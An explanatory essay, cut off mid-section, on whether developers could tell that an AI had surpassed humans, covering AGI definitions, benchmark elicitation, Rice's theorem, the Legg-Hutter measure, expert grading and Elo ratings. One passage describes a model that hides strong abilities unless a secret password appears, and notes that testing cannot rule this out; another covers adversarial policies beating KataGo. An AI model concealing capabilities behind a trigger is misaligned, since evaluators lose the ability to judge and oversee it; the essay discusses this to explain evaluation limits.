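# Would developers know if they had built an AI smarter than humans?

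## What "smarter than humans" means and who would have to notice it

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an AI model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that artificial general intelligence had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A system far beyond that level is called superintelligence. Brockman thought it reasonable to call Astra the first model of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said the same month that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a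 test or a threshold.

In films, an AI's arrival can have an exact date. Musser recalls in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that HAL 9000 of *2001: A Space Odyssey* went into operation on January 12, 1992, and that Skynet, in the early *Terminator* films, crossed its threshold on August 29, 1997. Developers of a real system have to work out what they have built from the trained model, its test scores and the impressions of people who have tried it. Whether they would know that it had become smarter than humans depends partly on how testing works and partly on definitions, because people use "AGI" and "superintelligence" to mean quite different things.

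### The definitions

Some of the earliest advocates of AGI defined it without mentioning humans. TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?* quotes Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who published a book on the subject in 2007. They defined AGI as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created.

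OpenAI's charter, a statement of the company's aims, defines AGI by comparison with people, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* interprets this as requiring both breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every action. Some retellings change the definition. Forlini has "all economically valuable work" instead of "most", and Scienceline (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, with no mention of work.

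In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier writing compared it with the best human brains in practically every field, so a system somewhat cleverer than the average person would fall well short. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Science Friday more simply that it means better than humans across the board. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets a higher standard, defining a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. It also places AGI and superintelligence on one continuum, which would mean that a system could move from one to the other without crossing any visible boundary.

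How well a system performs is separate from how many things it can do. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies systems on a grid of performance and breadth. Performance has five levels: emerging (about equal to an unskilled person), competent (at least the median of skilled adults), expert (the 90th percentile), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman (better than everyone). Breadth is either narrow or general. A strong chess engine is superhuman and narrow. Morris and colleagues rate the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging and general, and they reserve the term "superintelligence" for a general system at the superhuman level.

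The word "skilled" raises those thresholds. For a task such as writing English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English, so its median is higher than the whole population's.

### Which humans

Most of these definitions compare the AI with a person, and the choice of person can change whether the AI counts as smarter. The median adult cannot prove a theorem or draft a contract, so a system that beats the median adult at such tasks has not achieved much. An expert is harder to beat, but only in her own field.

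The AI researcher Miles Brundage and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, chose the best human experts as their standard. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes ten tasks they devised. To count as AGI, a system would have to equal or beat those experts on all ten, which include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Presumably no living person could do all ten, so a system that only just met this definition of AGI would already be well above any individual human.

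Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's article that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the most important parts of AGI existed in that year's models. Marcus said of the much stronger models of summer 2026 that "we just are not actually there yet". Some of this disagreement is about what the models can do, but I think a good deal of it is about how capable a model must be to count as AGI.

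Whether an AI is smarter than humans also depends on how much speed matters. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own. An employer who measures finished work per day might call that superhuman, though someone looking for ideas no person could have had would disagree.

Bostrom told TRT World that these differences did not matter much while AGI was far away, but become relevant as it gets closer. For OpenAI, the definition mattered contractually because an earlier agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to the arrival of AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, cites a report that reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and that he answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

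### Four events that can come apart

Suppose that a model does come to exceed people at something. Four different events are then possible:

- the model has the ability;
- a test registers the ability;
- the developer believes the result;
- other people accept it.

They need not happen together, or in that order. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig predicted that people would recognise the models of 2023 as the first true examples of AGI decades later, long after the models had gained the ability. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected ability to come before even the developer's belief. In a 1993 essay quoted by Live Science, he thought that the event that set off the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, might surprise the researchers involved.

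People can also credit a machine with intelligence it doesn't have. A machine passes the test devised by the computing pioneer Alan Turing if it convinces an evaluator that it is human. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that this tests human gullibility, and that what it takes to convince people keeps changing. He also doesn't treat the feeling that a turning point has come as evidence, because from any point on an exponential curve the stretch ahead looks impossibly steep and the stretch behind looks flat. He expects people to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

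A developer's belief is hard to identify because a developer is a company of many people. Brockman said of AGI, in an interview quoted by the AGI Society, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI's launch materials contained no such formal claim, according to Business Standard. A few days before the launch, the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Outside experts were questioning Brockman's claim within about a week, Information Age reported.

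Perhaps nobody should expect a single decisive result. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an argument that people should judge machines' intelligence as they judge each other's, from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. On this view, evidence accumulates and no one test is definitive. This is a sensible account of how people form beliefs, but it doesn't give developers a date on which their AI became smarter than humans.

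### Why nobody has a list of a model's abilities

The programmer of a tax calculator knows that it calculates tax, because she wrote the rules. A large language model such as Astra instead gets its abilities from training, which adjusts billions of numbers in a network. In the first stage, pretraining, a program has the network predict each next piece of an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct piece more likely. Developers can watch the average prediction error, or log-perplexity, fall during pretraining. In later training, such as reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks, people or programs grade the attempts, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make better-graded behaviour more common. Franzen writes that OpenAI attributes Astra's capabilities to both pretraining and reinforcement learning, with the latter meant to teach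 the model to connect information and carry out longer tasks.

Developers choose the text, the tasks and the amount of computing power, but they do not specify the abilities that emerge. Agüera y Arcas explains the breadth of these abilities by arguing that predicting the next word well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so training on one narrow task teaches a model to do many others. He and Norvig based their case for AGI on models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

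Someone therefore has to check for it. Aidan Clark, a researcher at OpenAI, said at the launch that the company judged the jump from its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using evaluations that it monitors early, during pretraining. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in remarks carried by Formosa Deportiva that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable.

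### What happens when a model takes a test

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know how much chemistry a new model understands, so three professors write 200 exam questions. Together with a rule of one point per correct answer, the questions form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare systems. The professors' own answers form the answer key. Forty doctoral students then take the test, and their average of 70% is the human baseline. Forty passers-by might have averaged 25%, and forty professors 85%, so the baseline depends on which humans the developer recruits.

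A model takes an exam through a harness, the software that passes it the questions, gives it tools and memory, and collects its answers. On the first attempt, with only the questions and no tools, the model scores 61%, worse than the students. An engineer then adds a calculator to the harness, tells the model to work through each problem in steps, and runs the test again. The same model then scores 83%. Using prompting, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do is called elicitation, and with more of it a third attempt might reach 90%. Provided that the model had not seen the answers beforehand, its best score so far shows roughly the least it can do, but nobody knows how much more it could do.

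Two years later every new model scores 96% or 97%. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. The real maximum may also be lower than 100%. If the professors made mistakes in six of their 200 answers, a model that gets all the chemistry right scores 97%, and a model that repeats the professors' mistakes can score higher. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the model that knew more chemistry was slightly worse.

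The harness made a larger difference to Astra than to the invented chemist. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into small game-like environments with no instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness discards that reasoning after every move so that comparisons between companies are fair. The month before, Nvidia had reported 100% on the benchmark's 25 public environments, using an elaborate system of its own. Franzen takes that result too as a sign of how much performance can come from the software around a model. It is debatable whether the ability belongs to the model or to the combination, but anyone who had seen only Astra's standard run would have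 underestimated what people could get it to do.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

Even a developer with perfect tests would have to combine the results into an overall judgment, which is hard because AI systems are better at some things than others. Seth describes current models as very good at coding or mathematical proofs and much weaker at common-sense reasoning.

In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, a novice scores 30 on each, a typical expert 70 and the best expert in the world 90. An AI system scores 95, 92, 89, 88, 85, 84 and 82 on seven of them, which might include proving theorems, programming and translation. It scores 21, 12 and 5 on the other three, which might be running a small shop for a month, following what happens in a crowded room and noticing that a customer is joking. The system is above the typical expert on seven tasks and below the novice on three.

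| Way of adding up | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten scores | 65.3 | A little below a typical expert |
| Lowest score | 5 | Far below a novice |
| Tasks won against a typical expert | 7 of 10 | Better than experts at most tasks |
| Tasks won against the best expert | 2 of 10 | Behind the best experts at most tasks |

The average depends heavily on who chose the tasks. Without the task on which the system scored 5, its average on the other nine is 72, which puts it ahead of the typical expert even though it hasn't improved at anything. An average also lets brilliance at proving theorems make up for an inability to run a shop. Counting the tasks on which the system wins avoids that problem but ignores margins, so a one-point win counts as much as a 25-point win. Judging by the lowest score is the strictest rule, and people do badly under it too. A professor of chemistry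 is a novice at law, and few experts would reach even a competent level on all ten tasks.

OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", comes closest to counting tasks, but with each task weighted by its value. The system passes on performance if the seven strong tasks account for 70% of the wages people earn from all ten, but fails if they account for only 40%. Forlini requires "all" rather than "most", so the lowest score decides the result. The same applies to Seth, who holds that true AGI has to be good at all cognitive tasks. Bostrom's standard is "virtually all", which seven out of ten does not meet on any ordinary reading.

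The choice of rule also affects how much warning a developer would get. If the system improves a little at a time, the count of tasks won rises from seven to eight to nine, much like the bits and pieces that Brockman described. Someone who goes by the lowest score would rate the system below novice level for most of that period, and would first call it the equal of an expert when its weakest score reaches 70. By then, the system may have been far beyond experts at the other tasks for years.

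## Theoretical arguments about whether superior intelligence can be detected

Every method of adding up scores relies on tests being able to reveal what a system can do. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used the mathematics of computation to argue that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". The paper, which predates today's chatbots, is mostly about whether anyone could reliably stop a superintelligence from harming people, and it covers detection only in one short section near the end. An earlier version with the same title (2016) made the claim in nearly the same words.

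### The argument from computability

A program that counts to ten will halt, while one that keeps counting upwards will run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, which of these will happen. Suppose somebody had written a checker that was always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

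Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

Alfonseca and colleagues list "display superintelligence" as one such property, but they work through the proof only for "harm humans". They imagine a program that first runs some arbitrary program and then, if that program ever finishes, does something harmful. A perfect detector of harmful programs would therefore reveal whether the arbitrary program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same construction works for superintelligence:

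1. Assume that a perfect detector exists. Given the code of any program, it correctly answers, in a finite time, whether the program displays superintelligence.
2. Take one program, S, that does display superintelligence. (If no such program is possible, there is nothing to detect.)
3. Pick any program T and any input I.
4. Write a new program, Q. When someone asks Q a question, it first runs T on I and throws away the result. Then it passes the question to S and repeats S's answer.
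5. If T halts, Q gives exactly the same answers as S, so Q displays superintelligence. If T runs forever, Q never answers anything, so it does not.
6. Give Q's code to the detector. The verdict on Q reveals whether T halts.

T and I could be anything, so the detector would solve the halting problem. It follows that there is no such detector.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The proof is valid, but it hardly depends on intelligence. If S is a program that adds two numbers, the same six steps prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it adds correctly, yet nobody takes this to mean that we might be unable to recognize a program that does.

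Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent a developer from gathering evidence about one trained model. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can often predict what a particular program will do, despite the halting problem. Their example is "busy beavers", the simple machines of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No general method identifies them at every size, but mathematicians have identified them at the smallest sizes. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate methods could make the error rate in spotting harmful machines arbitrarily small, though never zero. Being 99% sure would be enough for a developer to recognize a superintelligence, though it may not satisfy someone who wants a guarantee of safety.

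Real models also have limits that the programs in the proof lack. A language model does a bounded amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, and the developer caps the number of pieces, so the model always halts. Prompts also have a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle someone could try them all, so undecidability is not the obstacle. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces allows 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 pieces each.

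Alfonseca and colleagues would probably reply that such a model is not what they mean by a superintelligent machine. They define one as a machine that can simulate any other computer program and takes the state of the world as its input, and they say that existing techniques for verifying restricted programs would be useless at that scale. A model whose harness lets it write and run its own programs comes closer to their definition. But developers can still watch what it does, and they don't need to know how it would behave over an infinite future to see that it has proved a hard theorem.

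They also state the theorem too broadly, applying it to "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory. Whether a machine has more than a hundred internal states is a non-trivial property, and anyone can settle it by counting them. The theorem covers only properties of input-output behaviour, so whether it covers superintelligence depends on the definition. It does if superintelligence means giving better answers. If speed matters, two programs that give identical answers can differ in intelligence, and the theorem doesn't apply as it stands. Anyone can decide whether a program passes a particular exam with a time limit by running it until time is up and marking the answers. Goertzel and Pennachin's requirement of self-understanding may also depend on what happens inside the program. The proof needs a definition that gives a definite yes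 or no for every program, and there is no agreed definition that does this.

The weaker claim that no finite test can certify that a model lacks an ability still holds. Although one convincing demonstration shows that a model has an ability, a thousand failures may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. In an extreme case, a program might give mediocre answers unless the prompt contains a certain case-sensitive password of 20 letters and digits, and then give brilliant ones. There are about 7 × 10^35 such passwords, so a tester who tried a billion a second would need some 20 billion billion years to try them all.

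Statistical testing does only a little to rule out a hidden ability. A tester who tries 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no sign of the ability can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such prompts would bring it out. But users don't choose prompts at random, and once one person finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. So it is easier for developers to discover that a model is smarter than they thought than to establish that it isn't.

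### A formula for intelligence

A developer who settles for imperfect evidence still has to choose which tasks to test. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that avoids the choice by including every task, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and took the common idea to be an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

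Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** (pi) is the agent, meaning the system whose intelligence the formula measures.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, which could be a maze, a card game or an exam. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with a limit on the total reward. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) puts the limit at one, so that results from different environments are comparable.
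- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
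- **Υ** (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that an average over all environments cannot weight them equally, because there are infinitely many. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

The formula compares agents without reference to humans. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that makes the best possible use of everything it has observed, has the highest score. Humans would have a score too, and "smarter than humans" could simply mean having a higher one. But nobody can calculate either score. To find K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given environment, you would have to try every program shorter than the best one you know. Some would still be running when you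 gave up, and because of the halting problem, there is no general way to tell whether they would ever finish. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) names this as one of the measure's two major limitations. The sum also has infinitely many terms. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests replacing K with something computable, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* acknowledges that the original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

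Even the ideal version requires choosing a programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine", because the length of the shortest program depends on it. A made-up example with three environments shows how much this choice can matter, though real environments would need far longer programs.

| Environment | Weight in language 1 | Weight in language 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
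|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/32 (5 bits) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 1/32 (5 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Market | 1/1,024 (10 bits) | 1/1,024 (10 bits) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted total, language 1** | | | **0.119** | **0.104** |
| **Weighted total, language 2** | | | **0.053** | **0.132** |

In the first language, agent A scores as more intelligent, even though B does far better in the two more complex environments. Results like this are why *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticizes the weighting for favoring the simplest problems so heavily. In the second language, the maze has a shorter program than the coin game, and B scores higher even though neither agent has changed.

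Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, however complex the environment, which is negligible for very long programs. But the weights are powers of two, so a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats their suggestion of picking the reference machine by a rule, such as taking the one with the fewest states. That would determine the weights, but someone would still have to choose the rule.

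Real benchmarks involve the same kind of choice on a much smaller scale. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* notes that the formula still works if E contains only some environments. The professors gave each of the 200 questions on their chemistry exam a weight of 1/200, and everything else a weight of zero, when they decided what to ask. Any benchmark is a sample of environments with weights that somebody chose, and a developer who reports that a model beats people on it is relying on those choices.

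### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject what they call the linear model, on which AI climbs a single scale from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they think any reduction of this capacity to one number would be arbitrary. They conclude that there is no right way to weight all the types of cognitive task and combine the results into a score, because another model, about as plausible, will always give a very different figure.

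They also doubt that one underlying ability, or general factor, would justify a single scale. An IQ test may indicate a person's wider abilities because, in humans, skill at such puzzles perhaps goes along with other skills, but this may not hold for a machine. Human level is also an odd reference point, because we are less general than we think. Most of our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

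Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and to make bizarre errors even where it is strong. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On the linear model, that error alone would place the classifier far below humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to a human falling for an optical illusion, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers fooled by doctored images were responding consistently to features that people can't see.

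Someone trying to detect superior intelligence can't infer a system's overall ability from a silly error or from a brilliant result on one kind of task. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work this argument builds on, warns that people who expect AI to act just like us before it surpasses us may be caught off guard, because the humanlike stage may never come.

The best reply is that sometimes the weights don't matter. If agent B in the table had also won the coin game, no choice of language could have put A ahead. A system that does better than people at every task has a higher average under any weights, and its lowest score is higher too. Bostrom relied on this kind of judgment in 2014, when he called the AI of the time far below humans "on any reasonable metric". Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar judgment themselves when they agree that chess programs and self-driving cars are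 narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric.

The reply is weaker for a system that is better at nearly everything. Suppose a system beats typical experts by 10 points on 95 tasks out of 100 and trails them by 60 points on the other five. With equal weights, it leads by 6.5 points on average. The experts would come out ahead only if those five tasks received more than a seventh of the total weight, nearly three times their equal share. That might be reasonable if the five included learning from experience or noticing one's own mistakes, but a critic would have to argue for it. Anyone who judges by the lowest score would still put the experts ahead.

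By contrast, the earlier ten-task system scores higher than a typical expert if its three weak tasks count for less than about 24% of the total instead of 30%. Reasonable people could easily disagree about which weighting is right.

The arbitrariness matters most when a system is roughly level with people, and less as its lead grows. Developers could therefore be confident that a system was far beyond humans without being able to say when it overtook them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as our minds work differently from AI, so they doubt that developers will ever face such a clear case. Even if that prediction is right, Bostrom's "virtually all domains" leaves room for a few human advantages.

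### Surprise in the laboratory

A developer might also be surprised because the change happens too quickly. In a passage on how the singularity might begin, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, imagines the researchers' reaction: "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters...." In that scenario, a small adjustment turns an apparently lifeless system into a superhuman one, so nobody would have had a series of slightly weaker models as a warning.

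This is a conjecture, and Vinge hedged it with "likely" and "perhaps". It rests on his view that the change would be an intellectual runaway and therefore faster than earlier technical revolutions. He did expect symptoms beforehand, including the automation of increasingly high-level jobs. The "catatonic" part hasn't fit so far, because the models before Astra could already write programs and hold a conversation, and developers had plenty of chances to see them improve. A particular ability could still appear abruptly in a system that people thought they understood.

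Vinge also considered the possibility that a large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. In that case, there might be no single developer who could notice it.

Vinge distinguished between two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast, which an observer could recognise by measuring its speed. "Strong superhumanity" is a different and better kind of mind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say exactly what it would be like. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at a human insight. Humans might similarly be unable to recognise what a strongly superhuman mind had understood.

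### The smoke-filled room

Even good evidence may not persuade a group of people to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked eight groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the groups didn't react to the smoke or report it, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded 10% of the time. If the three students in each group had acted independently, each as likely to respond as a student alone, only about one group in 64 would have failed to respond.

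Yudkowsky argues that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are trying to look calm too. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but he thinks an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of an actual running AGI would make it generally accepted that AGI was near, because people can always explain a milestone in another way. In his view, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without techniques that generalise. Experts close to a breakthrough can also misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked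 a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

He also listed the signs that leading researchers said would convince them that AGI was imminent. One was being very impressed by how smart an AI seemed in conversation, which he thought would happen only after AGI had arrived. A reader later commented under the essay that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation, but still asked whether this made it an AGI or whether the reader's perception was wrong.

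Yudkowsky was writing mainly about advance warning, so even if his argument is right, the finished system could still be easy to recognize. The dispute over whether Astra was an AGI is some evidence that it wouldn't be. But if Astra wasn't an AGI, the dispute doesn't show how people would react to a real one.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher who studies the future of AI, agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she disputes the account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing. The person who was alone got up to investigate, but people surrounded by actors stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She guesses that alarms mostly help by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, such as those who are asleep. They also work through authority, or by making a noise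 so horrible that everyone wants to leave.

She thinks concern usually builds without a single decisive signal. For example, one person asks whether anybody else can smell something, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Scientists' worries about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) grew in roughly this way. In her view, a developer's staff could gradually become convinced as results accumulated and a few people risked embarrassment by speaking up early.

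Both arguments extrapolate far beyond their evidence. The smoky-room experiment tested only eight groups of students, and Grace's counterexamples include videos and tweets about people ignoring alarms. An AI company also differs from a room of strangers because it can pay people to look for warning signs. But its staff still watch one another's reactions, and if everyone is waiting for a colleague to call a result extraordinary, the company may be slow to believe its own test results.

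Grace points out that people build fire alarms rather than finding them in nature. Someone decided in advance how much smoke should set off the siren, when making that decision didn't look like panic. A developer could likewise write down, before training a model, which results would count as exceeding human experts and what would happen next. Grace doesn't expect an alarm to be more accurate than human judgment, and notes that the ones in student dormitories are no better than a random person at telling whether burned toast requires the fire brigade.

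## Measuring ability beyond the best human: contests, proofs and expert grading

Developers can decide in advance which results would count as beating human experts, but someone still has to grade the answers, and for many tasks only human experts are qualified to do so. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the risk researcher David Manheim argues that expert grading works while the AI is worse than its graders but breaks down as the AI approaches the level of the best graders. He uses "superhuman" to mean far better than the top humans.

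He imagines someone in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs. Mac Hack VI, a program of the time, could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Grandmasters could have graded each program's moves, and for decades the resulting rankings would have been about right. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters liked were no longer always the ones that won games, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless.

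### When experts write the answer key

Experts who write an answer key can make mistakes, as the chemistry professors did with their six wrong answers, and those mistakes can make a better model look worse. If the experts get 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90%, while one that copies the experts' answers scores 100%. A model could realistically learn to copy experts' mistakes, because developers often train models on labels that experts wrote.

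The score can also fall as a model improves. Suppose a model is as accurate as the experts and gives 100 wrong answers, 60 of which match errors in the key. It first corrects the 40 mistakes it doesn't share with the experts. When it then corrects the other 60, its score falls because those answers no longer match the key.

| Stage | Truly correct | Agrees with the key |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the experts | 90% | 92% |
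| After correcting the 40 unshared mistakes | 94% | 96% |
| After correcting the 60 shared mistakes too | 100% | 90% |

A developer who saw only the last column would probably conclude that training had gone wrong and go back to the second version. In this example, a model that is 90% correct outscores a perfect one whenever more than half of its mistakes match errors in the answer key.

Manheim gives a similar example from medicine, in which an AI finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one, and the answer key counts this as a false alarm. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, the AI was right, but somebody has to go back and check, and Manheim thinks this is unlikely. Treatments are even harder to assess, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them, and nobody would find out whether it would have worked.

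One remedy is to show the experts the AI's reasons wherever it disagrees with them. If the experts made 100 mistakes in a 1,000-question answer key and recognise 80 of them, the key becomes 98% correct and a perfect system scores 98%. This works only if the reasons are easier to check than to find, and if a persuasive system doesn't talk the experts out of correct answers.

### Contests and ratings

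Chess doesn't need graders, because the rules determine who won. The usual way to turn results into a measure of strength is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, so A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91% of the available game points. After each game, a player's rating rises if they did better than expected and falls if they did worse.

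Suppose engine A is 400 rating points stronger than the world champion, B is 400 stronger than A, and C is 400 stronger than B. In a 20-game match against the champion, A should score about 18.2 points, B 19.8 and C 19.98. The champion could hardly tell B from C, since both win almost every game. But C should take 91% of the points in a match against B, which would easily reveal the difference. This is Manheim's reason for ranking engines against one another, though he notes that the method works only in competitive fields.

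These rankings also showed that Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 didn't put engines far ahead of the best grandmasters. Manheim says that took about another decade. Vladimir Kramnik, then a world champion, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with Deep Junior in 2003. Kramnik lost to a later Deep Fritz by 4–2 in 2006. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) says that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and that writing a program that plays much better than he does isn't particularly difficult now.

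Contest ratings have limits too. Two perfect players would presumably draw every game of chess, so ratings would stop separating engines near that level. A rating also depends on which opponents a player has faced. For example, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo without being good at ordinary Go. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned its strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a bot built on KataGo. KataGo was still far better than people at normal Go, but nobody could have learned of the weakness from its rating.

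### Move 37 and the lessons from AlphaZero

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which went against convention. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating, called the move very strange, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network, which DeepMind had trained partly on human games, estimated the chance that a human would play the move at about one in 10,000.

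Commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, so they would have marked it down if they had been grading it. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by 4–1, and Go players came to admire the move. Winning a game doesn't prove that any particular move was good, but the result gave people a reason to look at this one again. In a field without a final score, experts might not have revised their first judgment.

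*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, tested whether experts could learn from a superhuman chess program. It used DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers looked for concepts in the network, meaning patterns in its internal numbers that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept only the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on a few example positions.

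Four top grandmasters took part in the experiment:

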